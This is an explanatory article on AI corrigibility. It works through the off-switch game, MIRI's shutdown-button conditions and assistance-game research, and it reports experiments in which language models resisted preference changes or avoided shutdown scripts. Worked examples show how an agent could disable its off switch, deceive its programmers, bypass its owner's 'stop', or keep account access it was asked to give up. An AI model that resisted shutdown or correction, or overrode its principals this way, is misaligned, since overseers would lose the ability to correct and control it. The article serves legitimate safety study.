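# Does deference that comes from value uncertainty count as corrigibility?

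## Two reasons an AI might accept correction

An AI system is corrigible if people can stop it, switch it off, retrain it or change its goals without it working against them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, introduced the term to the field in 2014. Designers want AI systems to be corrigible because they can't count on giving a capable system the right goals at the first attempt, and errors in those goals will last if the system resists correction.

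An AI may accept correction because it is unsure what people want from it and treats their objections as information. It may also accept correction after it has considered the objection and still judges that the people are wrong. In most daily use an observer could not tell the two apart, because the system stops in both cases. Researchers disagree about whether deference that rests on uncertainty counts as corrigibility, and about how long it would last in a system far more capable than the people correcting it.

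### Utility, expectation and evidence

The debate uses terms from decision theory. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, which is higher for outcomes the agent prefers. Because actions have uncertain results, the agent compares them by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A gamble with a 70% chance of gaining 10 and a 30% chance of losing 20 has an expected utility of 7 − 6 = 1, so an agent that maximises expected utility prefers it to doing nothing, which has a utility of 0.

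Bayesian updating is the standard rule for revising probabilities. The agent starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing the evidence. It multiplies each prior by the chance of seeing that evidence if the hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they sum to one. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes.

A textbook agent is uncertain about the world but has a fixed utility function. Under value uncertainty, the AI is also uncertain about its objective, so it has a probability distribution over what that objective is, usually over what a human wants. The essayist Scott Alexander (2022), in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*, compares this to telling an AI to maximise whatever is written on a paper in a sealed envelope. The AI has to guess what the paper says, and it treats a shout of "that's not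 it" as a clue. This uncertainty changes the AI's behaviour only if it can learn more about its objective. Otherwise, as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game*, it acts exactly as if it were certain of the average of the possible objectives.

### Why a fixed objective works against shutdown

A robot might have a utility function that gives 10 to a delivered cup of coffee and 0 to failure. If there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, its expected utility is 9. Suppose it can disable the switch first, and the delay would lower its utility by 0.5. Disabling the switch gives an expected utility of 9.5, so the robot does it, even without a survival instinct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made this point with the phrase "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", which Hadfield-Menell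 and colleagues repeat.

The same reasoning covers changes of goal. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent that maximises a utility function U and discovers that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. The agent still rates every future by U, and a future in which it pursues U* scores badly by U, so it has a reason to prevent the change, if necessary by deceiving the programmers about what it is maximising. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025), which reproduces MIRI's recent writing on the subject, gives the human parallel of a person who refuses a pill that would make her enjoy murder. She refuses because her present self objects to the murders, even though her later self would be content.

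This incentive exists unless something in the design removes or outweighs it, and it matters only for systems able to act on it. A simple program shuts down when someone presses the button. According to Soares and colleagues, the problem begins with systems general enough to consider disabling the shutdown code or talking the programmers out of pressing the button. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) makes part of this argument more rigorous with three theorems, which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause a button press, even when they have to give something up to do so.

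Paul Christiano (2017), in an essay also titled *Corrigibility*, objects that this default does not apply to an agent built to satisfy an overseer's current wishes, because the overseer has wishes about whether the agent guards its own goals. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus, a language model from the company Anthropic, resisted modification of its preferences. Alexander, in a later essay, *Why Worry About Incorrigible Claude?*, takes the result as proof that AIs do fight changes to their goals. The experiment shows that a trained model can behave this way, but the claim about nearly all capable agents still rests on the theoretical argument.

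### One instruction, two responses

Suppose an AI assistant manages a woman's household bills. It finds that she pays for two insurance policies that largely overlap and proposes to cancel one. She tells it to stop. The assistant has access to the account, so it could cancel the policy anyway.

The assistant's objective is to do what she would want, but it is not certain what that is. She may be glad of the saving, or she may keep the second policy for peace of mind and be upset to lose it. Suppose cancelling has a utility of +10 if she would be glad and −20 if she would be upset, and leaving things alone has a utility of 0. The assistant starts out 70% confident that she would be glad, so cancelling has an expected utility of 1, as worked out above, which is just enough to make the proposal worthwhile.

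The assistant also estimates how reliable her answers are. It expects her to say "stop" nine times in ten when a proposal would upset her, and one time in ten when she would be glad of it, because she is in a hurry or has misread the message. After she says "stop", the hypothesis that cancelling would upset her has a weight of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the hypothesis that she would be glad has a weight of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The probability that cancelling would upset her rises from 30% to about 79%, and the expected utility of cancelling falls to about −13.8. The assistant drops the plan because it now expects cancelling to do more harm than good.

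This is uncertainty-based deference. The AI accepts correction because it is evidence about an objective the AI is uncertain of, not out of obedience. The assistant would also have dropped the plan if it had found a diary entry that was equally informative about her feelings.

If the assistant instead starts out 99% confident that she would be glad, the same reliability for her word and the same update rule give weights of 0.009 and 0.099. The probability that cancelling would upset her rises only to about 8%, and cancelling still has an expected utility of 7.5. If the assistant's only reason to stop was the evidence in her answer, it no longer has one. A strictly corrigible assistant would still stop, because strict corrigibility means accepting correction even when the AI has weighed the correction as evidence and still judges it mistaken.

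| | Starts 70% confident | Starts 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility of cancelling before she says "stop" | 1 | 9.7 |
| Probability that cancelling would upset her, after "stop" | 79% | 8% |
| Expected utility of cancelling after "stop" | −13.8 | 7.5 |
| Assistant with uncertainty-based deference only | stops | cancels |
| Strictly corrigible assistant | stops | stops |

With these figures the two designs part at a starting confidence of about 95%. Below that level they behave identically, so no number of successful corrections in that range would reveal which one a person owned. (The example leaves out the option of asking her again. An assistant might well do that, but the same choice returns once she has repeated her answer and the assistant remains unpersuaded.)

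A strictly corrigible assistant stops when she tells it to, and by its own calculation this gives up an expected 7.5. Whether it is right to accept that loss depends on where the 99% came from. If the assistant understands her well, she loses a saving that she would have welcomed. If its designers chose a bad prior, or if she expresses her wishes in a way that its model of her does not allow for, then the 7.5 is part of the mistake, and her "stop" may have been the only chance to catch it. The assistant cannot find out which is true by repeating the calculation, because the calculation uses the prior and the model that are in doubt.

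### Two camps and a disputed word

The case for relying on uncertainty comes mainly from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which Russell founded. Its researchers study assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a human and an AI share one payoff that only the human knows. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a very small assistance game, the off-switch game, to show how an AI that is unsure of a person's preferences can gain by leaving its off switch working. They trace the AI's deference to its uncertainty about what the person wants and its belief that she is good at choosing what she wants.

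Alexander illustrates the idea's appeal with a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot with a fixed instruction pushes past her. If its objective is instead to do whatever the mother wants, which it has to infer from her behavior, it stays home without anyone having had to foresee the fire and write a rule for it.

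The critics are mostly at or near MIRI and include Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares, and Ryan Carey. Carey identified assumptions under which the result from the off-switch game fails. A year before the Berkeley paper introduced the game, Soares and colleagues had already dismissed simple forms of value uncertainty as a route to corrigibility, because designers can also make mistakes in the rule the AI uses to work out what it ought to want. In the household case, besides saving her insurance policy, the woman may want to change how the assistant interprets her replies. The assistant will judge that change by its present interpretation, which gives it no particular reason to think the change is needed.

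These critics instead want an AI that sees itself as its designers see it. Arbital's *Hard problem of corrigibility*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an agent that regards itself as incomplete and possibly flawed, and welcomes outside correction, including correction of its reasoning about correction. The entry contrasts this with an agent that averages over its uncertainty about the objective and then goes straight ahead with whatever scores highest. Yudkowsky and Soares maintain this demand in *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they ask for an AI that lets developers fix errors the AI itself would not count as errors.

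The two camps use the word "corrigible" differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply it to agents that allow people to switch them off, and conclude that assistance games lead naturally to "corrigible incentives". On that usage, the reason for the deference hardly matters. Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with "what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", which leaves the creators to judge what counts as a correction. The assistant that starts at 99% and cancels the policy does badly by this standard, however sincerely it is trying to serve its owner. *'Off-Switch Games' and Corrigibility*, a seminar notice from Cambridge, defines a corrigible system as one with an incentive to accept human corrections, which suits the Berkeley account well. It then reports disagreement over whether learning a person's goals from her behaviour can guarantee such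 an incentive in all cases.

Christiano uses "corrigibility" more broadly than either camp, for an AI that helps people stay informed, stay in control and repair what they have built. His agent turns off when its overseer presses the button because she wants it off at that moment, and it needs no new evidence about her deeper values. It would leave the insurance policy alone even if it were 99% sure that cancelling would benefit her in the long run, because it could be just as sure that she wants it to stop now. It is concerned with what the person wants, as in the Berkeley design, and is willing to stop even when it thinks continuing would be better, as in the MIRI ideal.

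The dispute over the word "corrigibility" is partly about what to aim for. In his account of the debate, Alexander describes two ways to succeed with a powerful AI. One is to build an AI so good that nobody ever needs to stop it, which Yudkowsky calls a Sovereign. The other is to build one that people can stop when it goes wrong. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect rule for learning human values would produce a good Sovereign, but he denies that it would produce a corrigible AI. He argues that an AI that already had the right values would gain nothing by letting people edit them, and that an AI with a slightly faulty rule would refuse the edit too. Russell thinks this misdescribes the proposal. In his view, an AI that starts from a weak prior and converges gradually would act cautiously and ask permission for as long as it had something to learn.

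### Three separate questions

Whether uncertainty-based deference counts as corrigibility depends partly on how corrigibility is defined. If it only requires an AI to stop when told to, under conditions that the designers expect, then the assistant that starts at 70% is corrigible. If it also covers cases in which the AI has heard the objection and remains unconvinced, the AI's reason for stopping matters. Someone could deny that uncertainty-based deference is corrigibility and still think it is the best safeguard available.

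How long such deference lasts as AI systems become more capable does not depend on whether we call it corrigibility. A better assistant learns more about its owner from her messages, spending and habits, and its confidence about what she wants may climb from 70% towards 99% without anyone intending it. Yudkowsky argues that an AI that has learned all it expects to learn has no further use for human correction. According to Alexander, his disagreement with Russell depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong picture of human values that no further evidence would correct. Alexander finds Yudkowsky's case sound if it could, and Russell's if it could not.

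It is unclear whether anyone can build the stricter kind. Soares and colleagues examined several designs and found none that met all their requirements. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reports that workshops with strong mathematicians did no better, and argues that the skill at getting round obstacles that makes an AI useful also helps it get round its operators. Nayebi (2026), however, offers a design with formal guarantees in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the MIRI researcher Max Harms proposes training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal, so that no other objective gives it a reason to resist. His proposal remains largely untested.

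## How value uncertainty produces deference in the off-switch game

The Berkeley case for uncertainty-based deference starts from the assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formally defined in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The off-switch game is a special case small enough to solve by hand, and its solution gives an exact condition for when an AI uncertain about human values will leave its off switch alone.

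### The assistance game

An assistance game consists of:

- a set of possible states of the world;
- a set of actions for the human and another for the AI;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state once both have acted;
- a set Θ of possible objectives, with a reward function that assigns a number to each state and pair of actions under each objective θ in Θ;
- a prior over the starting state and the objective;
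- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game starts with a state and an objective θ drawn at random from the prior. The human sees θ, while the AI knows only the prior. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, observe each other's choice and receive the same reward, which depends on θ. Both try to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards.

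The AI's goal stays the same, and learning changes only its estimate of the human's reward. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, an AI that watches someone in the morning should learn that she wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself.

Because the human and the AI share a reward, the human has a reason to teach. In one of the paper's examples, they make office supplies. She can make two items, and the AI can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 to her and a staple 0.48. If she chose as though she were working alone, she would make two paperclips, but the AI would learn only that she prefers paperclips. If it had started out treating every preference as equally likely, it would then make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. By making one of each, she gives up 0.04, but an AI that expects her to teach can infer that she values the two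 almost equally. It then makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also prove that there is an optimal way of playing that depends only on the current state and the AI's belief about θ. For an AI that plays this way, a human's objection matters only if it changes the AI's belief or physically changes the state of the world.

### Three moves and their payoffs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the off-switch game in its final form in 2017. The AI is considering a single action, whose value to the human is U. The human knows U when she chooses, but the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first and has three options. It can act at once and bypass her oversight, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can ask, by telling her what it proposes to do and waiting for her to either press the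 off switch or let the action go ahead.

| The AI's move | Value if she presses the switch | Value if she does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | U | U |
| Asks | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

The human and the AI both receive these payoffs. In the basic game, neither disabling the switch nor asking the human reduces them.

Let π(U) be the probability that she lets the action go ahead when its value is U. Asking then has an expected value of E[π(U)U], where E stands for the average over the AI's beliefs about U. If the AI doesn't ask, its best option is to act when E[U] is positive and to switch itself off otherwise, which is worth max(E[U], 0). The AI's incentive to defer is the difference:

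Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

Δ is the smaller of asking's margin over acting at once and its margin over switching off, so asking is the best move when Δ is positive. In *The Off Switch*, the slides for a talk on the game, Hadfield-Menell treats the margin over acting as an incentive to be corrigible and the margin over switching off as an incentive to be functional. The second incentive matters because an AI that switches itself off at the first opportunity is useless, even though it never resists anyone.

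The result depends on her choice being connected to U. Suppose she pressed the switch at random half the time. Asking about an action with an expected value of 4 would then be worth 2, so the AI would do better to act at once. If the expected value were −4, asking would be worth −2, and the AI would do better to switch itself off. However often she pressed the switch at random, the value of asking would lie between E[U] and 0. An AI that models its shutdown as a chance event therefore gains nothing by leaving her in control of the switch. Utility indifference, a design that compensates the AI for a shutdown, does not create a positive incentive to do so either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that, at best, it leaves the AI indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

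### Why asking a rational human is never worse

Theorem 1 concerns a rational human, who allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise. With such a human, Δ is never negative.

The proof compares the moves for each possible value of U. If U is positive, the human lets the action go ahead, so asking yields the same as acting at once and more than switching off. If U is negative, the human presses the switch, so asking yields the same as switching off and more than acting. Asking therefore matches the better alternative whatever U is, so its average value is at least as high as that of either alternative.

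In symbols, π(U)U equals max(U, 0) when the human is rational. Since max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0 for every U, its expectation is at least E[U] and at least 0, which gives Δ ≥ 0. The size of the incentive is

Δ = min( E[U | U > 0] · Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · Pr(U < 0) )

The left-hand term is the expected benefit the AI would forgo by switching itself off. The right-hand term is the expected harm it would risk by acting at once. If the AI gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, both terms are positive and asking is strictly the best move, even if the AI is 99.9% sure the action is good.

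Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a standard result on the value of information. Free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that uses it well, because the agent can always ignore it. If the human is rational, asking them gives the AI the same payoff as learning the sign of U for free and then choosing whether to act or switch off. Δ is the value of that information, so it is zero when neither answer would change the AI's choice.

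The stakes from the insurance case illustrate this, though the numbers are not from the paper. An action is worth +10 with probability p and −20 otherwise, and switching off is worth 0. Acting without asking has an expected value of 10p − 20(1 − p). A perfect human blocks the action whenever it is bad, so asking is worth 10p. When p is above two thirds, acting is better than switching off, and asking beats acting by 20(1 − p), the expected harm that the human's veto prevents. The difference is 4 at p = 0.8 and 0.2 at p = 0.99.

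The advantage shrinks as the AI grows more confident, but with a perfect human it never turns negative. At p = 0.99, the advantage is so small that an AI that lost more than 0.2 by waiting for her answer would go ahead without it.

### When the human makes mistakes

Corollary 1 deals with an AI that is certain of U. If U is positive, the AI's expected loss from asking is U multiplied by the chance that the human wrongly presses the switch. If U is negative, the expected loss is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that she wrongly lets the action go ahead. Asking is therefore optimal only if she is rational, and even then it only ties with the best alternative. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also shows, in a different version of the game, that an AI without uncertainty never finds it optimal to defer to an error-prone human.

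Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an AI that knew the human's utility function exactly might still lack some fact about the world that she has, and it could then choose an action that she knows would be disastrous. Her veto would still be useful to it. Certainty about what she values therefore removes the AI's incentive to defer only if the AI is also confident about what its action will do.

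Most cases lie between a perfect human and a certain AI. Suppose that the human in the illustration makes a mistake with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is now worth 10p(1 − e) − 20(1 − p)e. Compared with acting at once, asking saves 20 whenever she correctly blocks a bad action and loses 10 whenever she wrongly blocks a good one. The AI prefers to ask when the expected saving is greater than the expected loss:

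20(1 − p)(1 − e) > 10pe

Dividing by 10 and collecting the terms in p gives 2(1 − e) > p(2 − e), so the AI prefers asking to acting as long as

p < 2(1 − e)/(2 − e)

If she errs 5% of the time, the threshold is 1.9/1.95, or about 0.974.

| The AI's confidence p | Acting at once | Asking a perfect human | Asking a human who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.98 |
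| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 9.40 |

In the bottom row, acting beats asking the fallible human by about 0.3. The AI also switches itself off without asking if p is below about 0.095, because her occasional mistaken permission then does more expected harm than her correct permission does good.

With an error rate of 10%, the upper threshold is about 0.947, the same confidence at which the two insurance assistants' behavior diverged. Both calculations give this number because asking is better than acting only if a "stop" could change the AI's decision.

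The threshold also depends on the stakes. In odds form, it is the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain, multiplied by the odds that the human is right. In the illustration this is 2 × 19, so the AI stops asking when it puts the odds that the action is good above 38 to 1. If the possible loss were 2,000 instead of 20, the threshold would be 3,800 to 1. An AI therefore has a reason to consult a fallible person about a potential catastrophe even when it is very confident, but it will stop asking too early if it underestimates the harm.

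### The general formula

Theorem 2 extends the analysis from two possible values of U to a continuous range. Its proof assumes that the AI's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and variance σ². In that case

Δ = σ²E[dπ/dU] − |μ|Pr(C)

μ is the AI's best estimate of the action's value, and σ² measures its uncertainty about that estimate. The slope dπ/dU is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as its value to her increases, and E averages this slope over the AI's beliefs. C is a correction, in which the human overrules what the AI would have done on its own. She corrects it by pressing the off switch if μ is positive, or by allowing an action it would otherwise have dropped if μ is negative.

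The formula follows from Stein's lemma, a standard identity for normal distributions, which gives E[π(U)U] = μE[π(U)] + σ²E[dπ/dU]. When μ is positive, the alternative to asking is to act, which is worth μ. Subtracting μ leaves −μ(1 − E[π(U)]) + σ²E[dπ/dU], which is the stated result because 1 − E[π(U)] is the probability that she presses the switch. When μ is negative, the alternative is to switch off, which is worth 0, and E[π(U)] is the probability of a correction.

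The term |μ|Pr(C) is the loss the AI would expect if corrections came at random, and σ²E[dπ/dU] is the gain it expects from their dependence on U. If the human decides by tossing a coin, dπ/dU is zero and she overrules the AI half the time, so Δ is −|μ|/2. If her permission became less likely as U rose, the slope would be negative and asking could not be optimal.

For a rational human, π jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0. Putting this into the formula gives an incentive of about 0.40σ when the AI's best estimate is zero, 0.083σ when it is one standard deviation above zero, and 0.0085σ when it is two above. The incentive remains positive, as Theorem 1 requires, but falls by a factor of nearly fifty.

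Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a "noisily rational" human, who falls between the coin-tosser and the rational human. She allows an action worth U to her with probability π(U) = 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where β measures how prone she is to error. With β = 1, she allows an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 5 more than 99% of the time, so most of her mistakes concern decisions that matter little. As β approaches zero she becomes rational, and as it grows she comes closer to tossing a coin. Hadfield-Menell concludes in his slides that the less reliable the human is, the more uncertain the AI has to be to stay corrigible.

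Sometimes the AI should not defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car is almost certain what it should do, so σ² is small. Whether the toddler presses the off switch would have little to do with how well the car is driving, so the slope is close to zero. Δ is negative, so the car should keep the switch out of reach. The example depends on the toddler's limited capacity to reason, and they point out that the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

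The formula is not specific to children, however. If an AI rated an adult's judgement of its plans as low as the car rates the toddler's, and was equally sure of its own judgement, it would bypass her by the same calculation. The theory supports deference to people whose choices, according to the AI's own model of them, track their interests well enough.

### The cost of too much uncertainty

A larger σ² strengthens the incentive to defer, so a designer could encourage deference by making the AI as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the drawbacks of this approach by modeling a designer who programs an AI for a customer the designer has never met. U is normally distributed across customers, and the AI receives a noisy signal of this customer's U. The designer can keep the AI uncertain by programming it to treat the signal as noisier than it is.

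The AI produces the most value on average when it is as uncertain as correct Bayesian updating would leave it. Making it more uncertain than that raises Δ, its incentive to defer, but lowers the average value it produces. The loss of value from a stronger incentive also grows with the number of actions available to the AI, which the researchers set at one, four and eight. An AI that disregards good evidence about what its user wants has trouble picking the right action to propose, even if it always waits for permission. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same dilemma: an overly certain AI has little reason to let an irrational human switch it off, and an overly uncertain one is too inefficient to be useful.

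Designers therefore can't treat uncertainty as a safety setting and simply turn it up.

### Other sources of information

In the off-switch game, the AI can learn about U only by giving the human a chance to press the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. They point out that if the AI had another source of information, it might have an incentive to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself whether to act.

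The earlier illustration shows how this could happen. At p = 0.8, asking the human who errs 5% of the time is worth 7.4. Suppose the AI could instead disable the switch and read her diary, which would show whether the action was good with an error rate of 1%. Acting on the diary would be worth 7.88, so the AI would prefer to do that. It would also have no reason to consult her afterwards, because its confidence that the action was good would be about 99.7% if the diary indicated that it was and about 4% if not, and both figures are outside the range in which asking her is worthwhile.

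This AI starts out just as uncertain as one that defers, and it cares about the same thing. It bypasses her because it has a better source of information about her wishes than her decision at the switch. Uncertainty alone therefore doesn't produce deference. The AI must also expect her control over the switch to give it information that it can't get as well or as easily another way.

The basic game also has only one round, and it assumes that the AI's prior is the true distribution of U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left repeated decisions and misspecification to future work. Later variants relax other assumptions, such as that the human knows everything the AI knows. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), which drops that assumption, even an AI helping a perfectly rational human sometimes avoids shutdown.

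### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years researchers solved assistance games only in very small settings, such as grid worlds with about ten possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein et al., 2025) tackled a far larger game, based on the video game Minecraft, in which a human builds a house from a plan that the AI can't see and the AI tries to help. The plan corresponds to θ. It assigns one of ten block types (including air) to each position in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, which allows more than 10^400 possible plans. Both players gain a point for every correct placement or removal of a block and lose a point for every incorrect one.

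A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this task. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then separated prediction from action. They built AssistanceZero, an extension of AlphaZero, which reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by searching ahead through possible moves. AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict the probability of each block type at each position, along with the human's next actions. These predictions make value uncertainty an explicit part of the system, which then searches for moves that do well on average under them.

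With a simulated human, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the human's block placements and removals from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper built only about 3%. Sixteen real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert.

The players were impressed by how the assistant responded to corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break others that were wrong. In one case it had built the walls too tall, worked out the right height when the human removed a single block, and removed the other extra blocks. A working system thus treated corrections as evidence about a hidden objective and generalised from them, as the theory predicts.

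The study also bears on Theorem 1's assumption that the human is rational. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people play for training an assistant. The models that assumed people act optimally or nearly optimally predicted real players' actions poorly and produced the worst assistants. The best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded human play. Assuming rationality makes the theorem easy to prove, but an assistant that relies on this assumption will misread the people it works with.

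Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) later applied this approach to language in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. Their assistant uses a language model to guess what a user might mean and to simulate her answers to possible questions. It asks a question only when the expected improvement over acting at once outweighs the burden of asking. On a test of household planning, it satisfied 56–59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. In a separate question-answering test where the user could easily correct a wrong answer, it often inferred that there was no benefit in asking first. A language model played the user in both tests. The assistant uses the reasoning of the off-switch game but also accounts for the human's time, so it asks less when asking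 is not worth the trouble.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not test shutdown in their AssistanceZero study. Players in its Minecraft game can only move, place blocks, break blocks or do nothing, so the human has no off switch for the assistant to disable. The study does include a related warning about a training shortcut. To help the standard method learn, the researchers tried rewarding the assistant only for its own correct actions, instead of for the progress it and the human made together. They caution that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the human from acting so that it could take the actions itself.

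## What corrigibility requires when the AI disagrees

In the off-switch game, the AI leaves its off switch enabled because it expects the human's decision to improve the outcome. Definitions of corrigibility differ most over what an AI should do when it has heard an objection and is still not persuaded.

### The 2015 definition

Soares and colleagues call an agent corrigible if it "tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction". They list four requirements as a minimum:

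- The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not attempt to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least tells the programmers about the damage.
- It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems. Any agent it creates must also be corrigible.

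None of these requirements makes an exception for an AI that thinks the correction is a mistake. An insurance assistant fails the second requirement if it would obey "stop" but words its proposal misleadingly so that its owner won't say it. It fails the fourth if it doesn't cancel the policy itself but writes a separate program to do so.

Soares and colleagues also want the agent to have no incentive to break these requirements, so they reject penalties for deception. If an agent would gain by misleading its programmers, a penalty for "deception" gives it a reason to look for ways to mislead them that the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal, likewise calls an agent corrigible only if it has no incentive to manipulate, resist or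 deceive its operators.

To make the problem precise, Soares and colleagues study an agent with a shutdown button. The programmers have written a utility function U_N for normal operation, which is their first attempt at stating their goals and may be flawed. A second function, U_S, rewards safe shutdown. The task is to combine them into a single function U that meets five conditions:

1. U gives the agent an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
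2. U gives it no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives it no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. U gives it an incentive to build subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

The second and third conditions are hard to satisfy together. Suppose that carrying on is worth 10 to the agent and that there is a 50% chance the button will be pressed. If shutting down is worth 2, the agent's expected value is 6, so it would give up almost 4 to block the button. If shutting down is worth 15, its expected value is 12.5, so it would give up almost 2.5 to make sure the button is pressed. It might even do deliberate harm to frighten the programmers into pressing it. Both incentives disappear only if shutting down is worth exactly 10, and utility indifference is an attempt to keep the two values equal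 as circumstances change.

The fifth condition rules out an agent that is safe because it does nothing useful, but it conflicts with the fourth. Soares and colleagues ask how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour. The agent should not put this above everything else, because it could then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down. It is also unclear what shutting down means for an AI halfway through constructing a building. Stopping the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while dismantling the work could take days.

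### What it means to yield

By the simplest test, an AI is corrigible if it stops when told to. Testers can measure this, but the result may hold only under the conditions of the test. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 0% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 2% for its o3, but only to 72% for xAI's Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad takes this as a reason not to infer much from the original result, and the same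 caution applies when a model passes a single test.

On a more demanding reading, the AI would yield across a range of cases, including those in which it or its designers have made a mistake. Carey and Everitt (2023) express the difference formally in *Human Control*. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 that the AI shuts down. Their weaker condition is P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0, which means that the AI never keeps running after a request that actually arises. Their stronger condition, obedience, is P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where "do" means that someone imposes the request from outside, whether or not it would have arisen naturally. An AI that ensures nobody ever asks it to stop meets the weaker condition automatically but may fail the stronger one.

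On the third reading, the AI yields for a reason that does not depend on agreeing. Thorstad describes his dog picking up something disgusting on a walk and dropping it when told to. He explains that the dog prefers in general to eat the thing, but prefers to drop it when given a command. A dog that dropped it only because the command suggested it was poisonous would show uncertainty-based deference, and would stop obeying once it felt sure the food was safe.

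### Four cases

We can test all three readings on the insurance assistant from earlier. Cancelling the policy is worth +10 if its owner would be glad and −20 if she would be upset, and the assistant believes her answers are wrong one time in ten.

The assistant starts out only 70% confident that she would be glad. When she says "stop", it yields, but only because her answer has changed its mind. This doesn't show what it would do if it still disagreed.

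**The assistant is confident and right.** It starts at 99% confidence. She says "stop" because she has misread the message, but it cancels the policy anyway, and she gains 10. A defender of uncertainty-based deference can say that nothing needed correcting, because her words did not express what she wanted. The assistant still fails the 2015 definition of corrigibility because it did not tolerate her attempt to stop it.

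**The assistant is confident and wrong.** The prior, her answer and the calculation are the same as before, but she loses 20. The assistant cannot tell this case from the previous one, so no rule based on its own probabilities can make it go ahead in one and stop in the other.

The designer therefore has to choose one policy for both cases. Let q be the proportion of such disagreements in which the assistant is right. The expected value of overriding her is 10q − 20(1 − q), which is positive only if q is above two thirds. After hearing her objection, the assistant estimates q at about 92%. If that estimate is accurate, a strictly corrigible assistant gives up an average of 7.5 per disagreement. If the true figure is 50%, overriding her loses an average of 5 per disagreement. With these stakes, strict corrigibility is the better policy if the assistant overestimates q by more than about 25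 percentage points.

**The assistant expects to become confident later.** It starts out 70% confident that its user would be glad if it cancelled the policy. When she tells it to stop, it stops, and its confidence falls to 21%. It expects another month of her messages to settle the question. She now asks it to give up its access to her accounts. If this request carries no further information about the policy, and the assistant does not value her control for its own sake, keeping access is worth 0.21 × 10, or about 2.1. The 10 is the value of cancelling the policy if she would be glad, which the assistant could still do if it learned that she would be. Giving up access is worth 0. The assistant therefore leaves the policy alone today but has a reason to resist losing its access.

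| Case | Stops when told to? | Would stop if it or its designers had erred? | Has a reason to stop besides agreeing? |
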